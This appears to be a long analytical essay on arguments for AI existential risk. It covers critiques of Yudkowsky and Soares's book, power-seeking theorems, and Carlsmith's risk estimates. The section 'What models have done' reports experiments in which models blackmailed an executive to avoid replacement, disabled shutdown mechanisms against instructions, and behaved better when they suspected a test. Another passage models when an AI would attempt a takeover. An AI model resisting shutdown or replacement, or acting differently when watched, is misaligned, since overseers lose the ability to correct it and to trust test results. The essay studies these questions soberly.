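*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, attributes a similar argument to Yudkowsky. He thinks it sounds insane to warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to agree to voluntary audits. If a plane has a 50 per cent chance of crashing, you ground it before calling in the engineers. This is a good argument for making the demand fit the risk, but not for claiming certainty, since grounding the plane is obviously right even when a crash is only 50 per cent likely.

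### An Oxford philosopher's "enormously important"

A misunderstanding over the book gives better evidence that readers discount mild language. In a critical review posted online, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important". Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as though MacAskill were basically content with how things were going. Bensinger later explained that "enormously important" could have been a polite way to describe a 1 in 10,000 chance.

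MacAskill thought the risk was high, and gave 1 to 40 per cent as an example of what he meant, which is 100 to 4,000 times greater than 0.01 per cent. He had said 1 to 10 per cent on a podcast. Bensinger wondered whether MacAskill's phrase was "the Oxford-philosopher way of saying" that humanity was playing Russian roulette. MacAskill had some sympathy with the complaint that his review lacked alarm, and said he was happy to call the situation crazy.

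If Bensinger, who has worked on AI risk for years, can misread MacAskill's review this badly, a senator might too. But Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, understood the review correctly. He thought the fault was Bensinger's, and said that an AI model he had asked agreed with him. One misreading can't show how common the problem is, but it does suggest a simple remedy. MacAskill could have included a percentage in the review to show readers how worried he was, without committing himself to anything he didn't believe.

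### What officials and endorsers said

Soares also thinks officials respond well to candour. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that self-improving AI would wipe out humanity, and he thought it could start in as little as three years.

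The guests had clearly misjudged him. But the official held his view before anyone at the table was frank with him, so the story doesn't show that frankness changes minds.

The early reactions to the book are somewhat better evidence, and Soares explained how he gathered them. He approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey mostly didn't answer, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly.

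The endorsements vary in strength. Soares reprints several of them in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, wrote that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". The economist Ben Bernanke wrote of risks that AI "could pose". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he doubted that current development would lead to extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Experienced people were evidently willing to endorse a very blunt book, as Soares had been telling his colleagues, though some of them used more cautious language than the book did.

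Soares's friend from SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements and began to reconsider, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Soares had hoped that politicians, journalists and neighbours would be taking extinction seriously by the end of 2025. The following March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with him on the premise that nearly everyone else had moved on.

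Much of the supplement is about a different kind of caution, raising deepfakes, job losses or bioterrorism instead of superintelligence. Soares argues that people tend to sound slightly off when they make arguments they privately consider secondary, and that solving these other problems won't solve the main one. This seems right, but the criticism doesn't apply to someone who talks about superintelligence and sincerely puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. Soares says he uses "cowardice" to describe what people leave out, not their tone.

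### Reviewers who share the worry

Several of the book's critics are also afraid of AI. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, says she takes superintelligence seriously but objects to the book's certainty. Her *More Was Possible* (2025) argues that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, a jump the book covers in two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier replies that if AI improves gradually, people get many attempts on weaker systems that resemble the dangerous one.

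Bensinger denies that the argument needs a sudden jump in AI capability. He describes the book's fictional disaster as a gradual scenario in which AI stalls at around the human level, while Collier describes it as one in which an AI wakes up overnight with new abilities and a plan to take over the world. Bensinger says a slow takeoff helps only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The comparison holds only if people learn nothing useful during the takeoff, which Collier disputes.

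She thinks such details matter because policies depend on them. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, although companies train leading models on tens of thousands. A limit that low makes sense if a single undetected project could end the world, but much less sense if several competing AIs would visibly become dangerous over some years. In a later exchange in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she complained that Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that current methods will fail, rather than that they might. She would have accepted a title about an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die.

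Collier also objects that Yudkowsky's conclusion hasn't changed since 2006, even though he expected people to write AI by hand then and companies now train it on human text. Part of his argument has changed, though. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the book doesn't lean heavily on the old fragility thesis, because current methods are too crude to produce a near miss. Yudkowsky now expects an AI to learn goals that look roughly right in training but turn out to be very different elsewhere, which is close to the "context change thesis" he wanted in 2013.

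The Argument's reviewer, who has been debating Yudkowsky for years, found the book maddening because it "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states". According to the reviewer, the book argues for three premises but relies on two more that it hardly defends. The three are that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that does so as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The first undefended premise is that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals. Karnofsky had raised much the same objection to this idea in 2012, when he wrote about tools and agents. The second is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer still concluded that no company should be trying to build superintelligence.

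Another critic complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When he reposted the review, Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, he added that a report by Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Researchers had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 per cent of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3 per cent of the time when told that a good grade would. The models behaved as if they wanted something, but they seemed to want to spare somebody, which is unlike the alien motive the book predicts.

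MacAskill's disagreement is mainly about strategy. He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down at the critical time. He worries that readers will neglect these measures, or decide that a worldwide ban is hopeless and give up. He once tried to persuade a potential donor who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. The donor took the danger very seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear it. MacAskill guesses that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* largely caused this reaction. His evidence is one conversation and a guess about its cause, so it is about as strong as Soares's dinner anecdote.

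Bensinger argued that even a 10 per cent chance of ruin would justify desperate measures, since nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for 10 per cent. Shlegeris thought that weaker claims, such as that the companies are reckless and governments should get involved, were the ones that mattered for decisions, and that the book stressed a much stronger claim that it failed to justify. Bensinger agreed that these points mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or higher. If so, the policy doesn't require the strong claim. Duleba gave the best defence of including it, which is that MIRI is saying what it believes to be true.

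### When a bold forecast fails

A blunt forecast that fails can discredit later ones. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds, fairly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Bensinger points out that Yudkowsky also won a bet about how quickly AI would improve at mathematics against Paul Christiano, who expected AI to progress more smoothly.

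The book's central sentence is unlikely to be proven false soon, because only an actual superintelligence could do that. The claims around it could be discredited sooner, especially the claim that researchers won't learn to control AI in time. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Wei Dai warned that if the next few years bring progress on controlling AI, or something that most people can't tell apart from progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that it couldn't switch to other arguments for slowing down. Wei Dai had told MIRI in 2011 that it was overconfident about solving the problem quickly, and now thought it was probably overconfident about how hard the problem was.

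MIRI's defenders replied that it should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That rule is honourable if MIRI risks only its own reputation, but Wei Dai worried that a mistake would also hurt everyone else calling for a pause. He put the chance of losing most of the future's value through a failure to control AI at about 50 per cent. Even if that problem were solved, he saw about a 50 per cent chance of losing it some other way, which makes the total risk about 75 per cent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). He thought this more than justified a pause, an argument that doesn't depend on knowing that the technical problem is nearly impossible.

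## Whether the step from possible to likely can be supported

Bostrom's defenders and the critics who find his theses too weak agree that many goals would give a machine some reason to gain power. They disagree about whether anyone can justify the further claim that the AI people build will probably seek power. Researchers have tried to support this claim in two ways. One is to count goals and prove that gaining power would help achieve most of them. The other is to put real AI systems in situations where survival or control would help them and observe what they do.

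### Three times in four

Bostrom's 2012 paper gave no way to count goals, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied one.

A machine has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, where it will stay forever. The right door leads to three rooms, and it can pick any one of them and stay there forever. Nobody knows how much the machine values each room, so suppose each value is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the one it values most. Three of them are on the right, so going right is best three times in four. With 999 rooms on the right, it would be best 999 times in 1,000.

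Staying on is the better choice for most goals a machine could have, because being switched off is a single outcome and staying on leads to several. This holds even though the machine has no fear of death and no urge to dominate anybody.

The random numbers aren't essential. If the four values are fixed at 10, 5, 2 and 1 and shuffled among the rooms, the 10 lands on the right in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. The theorems of Turner and colleagues rely on this kind of shuffling. In these theorems, "most" is a technical term meaning that at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the option with more to choose from as favour the other.

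"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a given position as how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If each room's value is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one room has a power of 0.5, and an agent that can choose between two rooms has about 0.67. The paper also applies the theory to Pac-Man. If going left kills the player at once, and going elsewhere lets the player reach thousands of other lasting states, most reward functions favour not going left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

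The shutdown result depends on several assumptions:

- The machine acts optimally, so it never misjudges what serves its goal.
- It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. Anything it has to pay or put up with on the way to the right-hand rooms therefore counts for nothing.
- The environment has a finite number of states, and the machine can always tell which one it is in.
- Every arrangement of the rewards counts equally.

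Turner later extended the results beyond optimal agents to agents that settle for a good enough outcome and to some agents produced by training. He concluded that the results depend on whether changing the goal can easily redirect the agent from one outcome to another.

The assumption about counting is harder to relax. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we should not expect an arbitrary one. They prove that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that such agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents". They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from others. Their work replaces Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" with a precisely defined "most", but the result depends on new conditions on the agent and its environment.

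### Counting is not forecasting

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it predicts much. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle these values among the four acts, a crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 arrangements, just as the right-hand door did. But his upbringing did not assign his values at random, so it doesn't follow that he will commit a crime three times in four, or even that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. He thinks that a reasonable training process wouldn't assign values at random either.

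This is a good objection to treating the count as a probability. It shows only that someone has to find out whether training makes dangerous arrangements rare. Turner and colleagues had nearly made this point in a footnote, where they allow that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the "off" state with a large set of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. A machine in Dreamland can move around and do things like count sheep, but it can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has four rooms and the rest of the world has three. Dreamland then contains the best room four times in seven, and adding more rooms makes it more attractive still. If this result holds, engineers could easily get machines to retire by making Dreamland large enough.

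A defender will probably say that all of Dreamland should count as one room, because no sensible machine would care which room it counts sheep in. That seems right, but the same question then applies to the other three rooms. If the machine sees little difference among them, they too count as nearly one room, and the odds fall towards even. The figure of three in four therefore depends on which differences the machine cares about, and so on its goals, which the theorem was supposed to let us ignore.

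Still, there is probably far more that a machine might care about in the world outside Dreamland than in being switched off, so the direction of the result is plausible even if the number means little.

### If somebody did draw goals at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out what she would probably do.

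Gallow begins by separating two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that resources would be useful to Sia and that it would be rational for her to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his own projects, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time. Only the claim about pursuing resources predicts behaviour, and he calls switching between the two a motte-and-bailey.

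He proves that in any single choice between two acts, Sia's random desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one of them is seizing the world's resources. He lets Sia care about her acts as well as their results. For example, a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose people's atoms.

With more than two options, or several choices in a row, Gallow does find some biases:

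- **Leaving less to chance.** A certain outcome may be wonderful or dreadful by Sia's standards, while a gamble over many outcomes tends to average out as middling. The gamble is therefore less likely to be her favourite of several options. The effect can be small. In one of his illustrations, the chances of her choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose someone offers to change Sia so that she will always pick prize A. If she refuses, she can pick either A or B. This is the case of the doors again, with two rooms against one, so if the values all come from the same distribution she refuses two times in three.
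- **Having more choices later.** Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. She will probably wait on the first day, for much the same reason that the machine goes right.

Gallow shows that the bias towards more choices can favour risking death over staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Killing all humans might leave her with fewer choices, since other people constantly force decisions on us.

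He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither.

One of his own results, though, is that if Sia has *n* options, each has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With four options, that minimum is 12.5 per cent, which would be terrifying if one of the four were killing everyone. With 40 options, it falls to about one in 550 billion. Nobody knows how many options a superintelligence would have, or how to count them, so the result gives little reason for either alarm or reassurance.

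Gallow keeps only one of the five convergent goals on Bostrom's list, the preservation of one's final goals. He also weakens "likely to be pursued" to something like "more likely, in many decisions, than if every option were equally likely". *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* would remove that goal too, since it denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

### Rather than what?

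Whether resources help with a goal depends on what the agent would otherwise have done, and Nathaniel Sharadin bases an objection on this point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The natural answer to what it means for an action to promote a goal is that the action makes success more likely, but this leaves open what the action is being compared with. The comparison can't be with doing nothing, because doing nothing is sometimes the best policy. For example, a job applicant who will get the post unless he pesters the department promotes his goal by doing nothing. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative.

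His example is a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he almost always has a better chance of getting it by eating human flesh than by eating poison. This is a reason to avoid Brett only if he has nothing else to eat.

Almost any goal an AI might have is easier to achieve with extreme resources than with none, but that is dangerous only if the AI has to choose between those extremes. Sharadin remarks that we could prevent that choice by giving every AI a basic income. The worrying claim is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with extreme resources than with moderate ones, which he thinks is false. For example, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, and a fortune would get in the way if he wanted to be middle-class.

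Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips partly answers the gum objection, at least for an agent that isn't in a hurry. People stop at one dollar partly because they have other things to do.

Sharadin also considers goals with no natural end, such as calculating the digits of pi. He argues that even if extreme resources would help with these, trying to get them is difficult and can fail disastrously, so a machine may do better by aiming for less. This is persuasive for a machine surrounded by rivals, but less so for one that could take nearly everything at little risk, because then there is little difference between the value of having the resources and the value of trying to get them.

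He also considers a rival account of promotion, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal. Adding a dollar to his million doesn't make the world any more like one in which he has bought gum. But by this standard, buying flour doesn't seem to promote the goal of having a cake either, so Bostrom shouldn't be troubled much if the account doesn't support him. Its defenders usually bring probability back in, which raises the same questions about alternatives.

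The objection adds "rather than" to Bostrom's thesis. Without it, readers may supply whichever alternative makes the claim sound both true and frightening.

### When nearly everything is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends part of what the others attack. He treats power as the ability to bring about a range of results, including gambles. An agent has more power in one position than in another if the first lets it do everything the second does, and more.

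Power in this sense is convergent. An agent with random goals will choose the more powerful of two such positions more than half the time. If one position widens the agent's options in every direction, so that it can improve slightly on any result whatever its goals are, the agent will almost certainly choose that position. Survival roughly fits the definition, because a living agent can usually get the result it would have got by dying if it does nothing. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore it.

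Real choices are rarely this simple, because taking one option usually closes off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which of them an agent with random goals will tend to choose. To illustrate his argument, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any single outcome to a probability of one half, leaving the rest at one sixth each. The table shows the best expected score for two kinds of agent.

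| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that dislikes only one thing wants protection from it, while an agent that likes only one thing wants a better chance of getting it. We can't say which position an unknown agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

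Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty could not be in a better position, whatever it wants, and having almost that much power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects most goals to favour seizing such power when an agent has a good chance of getting it, unless the attempt would require giving up a great deal or the agent can expect to do very well without it.

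Whether an AI would attempt a takeover could depend as much on its satisfaction with ordinary life among humans as on its abilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. If it expects 0.6 from cooperating with people, it should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it expects 0.95 from cooperating, it needs a chance above 95 per cent.

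Tarsney thinks that convergence may predict very little in a world where many agents have comparable power, as people do now. His result strengthens Bostrom's "many" to "most", but only by narrowing "a wide range of situations" to those in which near-absolute power is a real prospect. Bostrom had put much the same limit on his boldest passage, which is about a superintelligence without rivals.

Even absolute power need not hurt anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as would presumably happen between humans and a paperclip machine. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals, but he points out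 that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### How much power?

None of this settles how far an AI would go. In an earlier paper, Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Goal Realization: certain things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals.
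2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he does pursue it, in the sense that he hopes to get his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for disaster depends on how far an agent would go to get something useful, which Bostrom's thesis doesn't specify and Thorstad thinks the theorems don't establish.

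A theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closest to supporting the step from possible to likely. They divided the universe into regions and imagined an agent that tries to maximise the total value of all of them. The agent will readily strip a region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources elsewhere, which is catastrophic if humans live there. Thorstad objects that this conclusion depends on how the agent makes trade-offs and doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. On this reading, the danger depends on assuming that the agent is indifferent to us, and the theorem doesn't show how likely that is.

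Thorstad also complains that the models describe a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to capture with basic theories of learning by reward. Häggström's reply to the objection about the Go machine applies here too, since a machine could understand morality and still not care about it. Thorstad answers that this needs an argument, because designers will presumably try to make the machine care.

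Many people argue for the step from possible to likely on the grounds that developers will accidentally give AIs the wrong goals. Thorstad doesn't deny that this happens. Researchers rewarded one system for the height of a red block, hoping it would learn to stack the block on a blue one, but it learned to stand the red block on end. Another learned to collect keys and use them to open chests, but when there were plenty of keys it ignored the chests.

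An AI can have slightly wrong goals, such as overrating green tea, without being dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care far too little about people, or so much about something else that people hardly counted. Thorstad thinks that broadly trained language models are much less likely than simple systems to go wrong in these ways. He asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

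His test shows that the model gave the right answer to a question about an imaginary case, but not what a model will do when it has an actual task and the means to cheat.

### What models have done

Companies train models on enormous amounts of human writing and then reward the behaviour they want, so a model's goals are not drawn at random. Experiments on these models can therefore raise or lower an estimate of how likely dangerous behaviour is. They do not affect the orthogonality thesis, because it is a claim about what is possible.

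Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading models from several companies. Each model ran the email system of a fictional firm, where emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and had an embarrassing secret. Many of the models tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, the models behaved properly.

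These results bear on the self-preservation part of the instrumental convergence thesis. They show that models trained to be helpful will sometimes do serious wrong to avoid replacement. But the researchers designed the situation to leave few good options and put the secret where the model would find it, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

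The cause is also uncertain. Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement was going to have the same goal. A model that valued survival only as a means to its goal would not need to survive in that case, so these models may have been imitating the many stories in which threatened machines fight back. Imitation would make the blackmail no less harmful, but the blackmail would then be poor evidence for Bostrom's explanation.

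In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some cases they did so up to 97 per cent of the time.

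This looks like the avoidance of shutdown that Turner and colleagues predicted for most goals. But the models had also been told to complete the problems, and small changes in wording made a large difference. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the models they tested stopped resisting once the instructions clearly put shutting down ahead of finishing the task. If that is typical, the models were aiming less at staying on than at following their instructions as they interpreted them. A randomly drawn goal would very rarely be like that, so this is some evidence that training makes models very different from the random agents in the theorems.

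These two experiments support, at most, Thorstad's Goal Pursuit. They don't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the models were trying to keep a position at one firm or finish a set of maths problems, and nothing they did was a step towards controlling humanity.

Good behaviour in such experiments is hard to interpret as well. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, good results are weaker evidence than they appear, for the reason Bostrom gave in his argument about the treacherous turn.

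## Whether the theses tell anyone what to do

Accepting both of Bostrom's theses does not settle whether to fund safety research, support a ban on large AI projects or take a job at an AI company. The orthogonality thesis does rule out making AI smarter and trusting that it will become kind. The founders of the Singularity Institute had roughly that plan in 2000, so the thesis would have been useful to them. It is much less useful to someone who never expected intelligence alone to make AI kind. That person needs to know how likely disaster is, how much each option would reduce the risk, and what downsides each would have.

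### What Caplan granted

The economist Bryan Caplan was such a person. Yudkowsky had sent him four statements and asked which of them he denied, and Caplan answered on his blog in March 2016:

- **Orthogonality.** Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge.
- **Instrumental convergence.** He agreed with all of it, including that a paperclip machine would have reason to use your atoms and to hide its real aims until it was nearly certain to win.
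- **Rapid gains in capability.** Yudkowsky had written that there was a "possibility" of these in scenarios that seemed more plausible than not. Caplan disagreed, at least in spirit. He thought Hanson had won the debate about FOOM, and he complained that everything is possible in every scenario. He wanted a probability with a date.
- **Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.** He disagreed. No creature is automatically nice, humans included, so this seemed to him a flimsy reason to worry.

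Yudkowsky conceded the complaint about wording and agreed that "only probabilities matter". He wouldn't name a year for advanced AI, though he said his own plans seemed to assume 8 to 40 years. He did offer a test, saying he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after an AI could match people at everything that can be checked in an hour's conversation.

Caplan also suggested that, to repair the argument, Yudkowsky needed to say that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he feared those no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. Giving AI a larger role made him slightly less worried, because human error and passion had so strongly affected nuclear politics.

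Caplan was right that the conclusion needs the extra premise. But a reader pointed out that he had agreed to instrumental convergence very quickly. If machines with many different goals have reason to take people's resources, someone could build a dangerous one by accident, even without a malevolent government. Caplan could answer that having a reason to do harm isn't the same as being able to, and that he had rejected the claim about rapid gains. Yudkowsky's follow-up question addressed the disagreement more directly than his original list. He asked whether Caplan thought a paperclip machine would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, would never get much smarter than people, or was unlikely to be built by mistake. Both theses are compatible with any of those answers.

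Another reader gave each of the four statements at most a 50 per cent chance of being true, multiplied the chances to get about 6 per cent, and concluded that we've "probably got nothing to worry about".

### Stakes in place of odds

A 6 per cent chance of losing everyone might seem like plenty to worry about. People who take this line say that Yudkowsky doesn't need to show that disaster is likely, because a weak claim is enough when the loss would be so large. Their reasoning uses expected value:

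expected benefit of a precaution = fall in the chance of disaster × size of the disaster

The claim that AI could kill everyone is not enough to show that a research programme is worth funding, because that also depends on how much the programme would lower the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, which is very good value. If the programme lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average, at $125 million each, and the money would do far more good elsewhere.

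Yudkowsky and colleagues used a modest version of the argument in 2010, writing that "the size of the stakes" and the uncertainty about timing made it sensible to allow for advanced AI arriving in the medium term. This seems reasonable, since people would only have to include the possibility in their plans.

Taken further, the argument has a problem that Bostrom himself illustrated in a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet, however unlikely he is to keep his word. Anyone who lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything can be exploited in the same way. The objection loses its force if the probability is a few per cent, because people insure their houses against much smaller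 risks. It is stronger when applied to a particular donor or researcher, whose own effect on the outcome may be tiny even if the danger is large.

People can also use the argument to support faster AI development. *Beyond Catastrophe* criticizes analyses of AI risk for leaving out equally extreme good outcomes, which it calls "uber-beneficence". If a possible catastrophe is a reason to stop, the chance of such outcomes is a reason to hurry, and nobody can compare the two without estimating how likely each is.

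*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) applies the argument that AI is dangerous to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from people's and can do things no individual can, yet few people expect them to destroy the world. One can reply that corporations depend on human workers, who limit what they can do and can refuse to do it. This reply is good, but it relies on a fact about corporations, and the argument about AI needs similar facts about AI systems.

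### Six premises and a number

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, stated every condition in a version of the case for AI risk and gave each a probability. He considered AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; makes and carries out plans; and understands fairly accurately what it could do with power over people. He asked whether such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly that humanity permanently loses most of what its future could have been worth.

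| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such AI at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some AI in use does seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
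| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5 per cent "disturbingly substantive", whereas Caplan's reader had found about the same figure reassuring. They disagreed about how large a chance of catastrophe people should tolerate, and no thesis about intelligence can settle that.

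Carlsmith repeatedly said that his figures were rough. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. But because he had separated the premises, readers can see how revising them would change the total. If either of the 40 per cent premises rises to 80 per cent, the total doubles to about 10 per cent, and if both do, it reaches about 21 per cent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his own total to more than 10 per cent, which doubling just one of those premises would have been enough to produce.

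The same arithmetic applies to precautions. The total would halve if research made safe AI easier to build and so cut the probability of the third premise from 40 to 20 per cent, or if better emergency measures did the same for the fifth. Halving any premise's probability halves the total, so it makes sense to start with the one that is easiest to halve.

Carlsmith left what to do as "a further question", but his employer, Open Philanthropy, based its choice of causes on beliefs about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls that his team's job was to write down these beliefs, which somebody had summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team wanted to produce something like GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets, so that outsiders who didn't trust the staff could check the reasoning. A member of LessWrong had asked the Singularity Institute for much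 the same thing in 2010.

Carlsmith's argument relies very little on Bostrom's theses. He mentions orthogonality in a footnote to his discussion of the last premise, where he points out that intelligence and good goals could be strongly correlated in practice even if the thesis is true. He gives the third premise a probability of 40 per cent largely because people train AI by searching for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what those systems are aiming at.

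### Soares and the multiplied doubts

Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's report was well reasoned but that its 5 per cent estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who want to look reasonably unsure assign each step of an argument a probability near 50 per cent. An argument with *n* steps then gets a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, regardless of its subject. Carlsmith had used both a three-step and a six-step version, for which this method gives 12.5 per cent and about 1.6 per cent, and his estimate fell between those two figures.

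Soares thought that later steps should get much higher probabilities than earlier ones. If the first few steps of someone's story come true, that person was probably right about how things work, and the rest becomes more believable. He also showed that the same method can be biased in the opposite direction. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

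Carlsmith replied that some stories really do require many things to happen, so nobody should expect, for example, to be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark shortly after winning the lottery. He also denied that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since people might get through with less than 20 years' warning.

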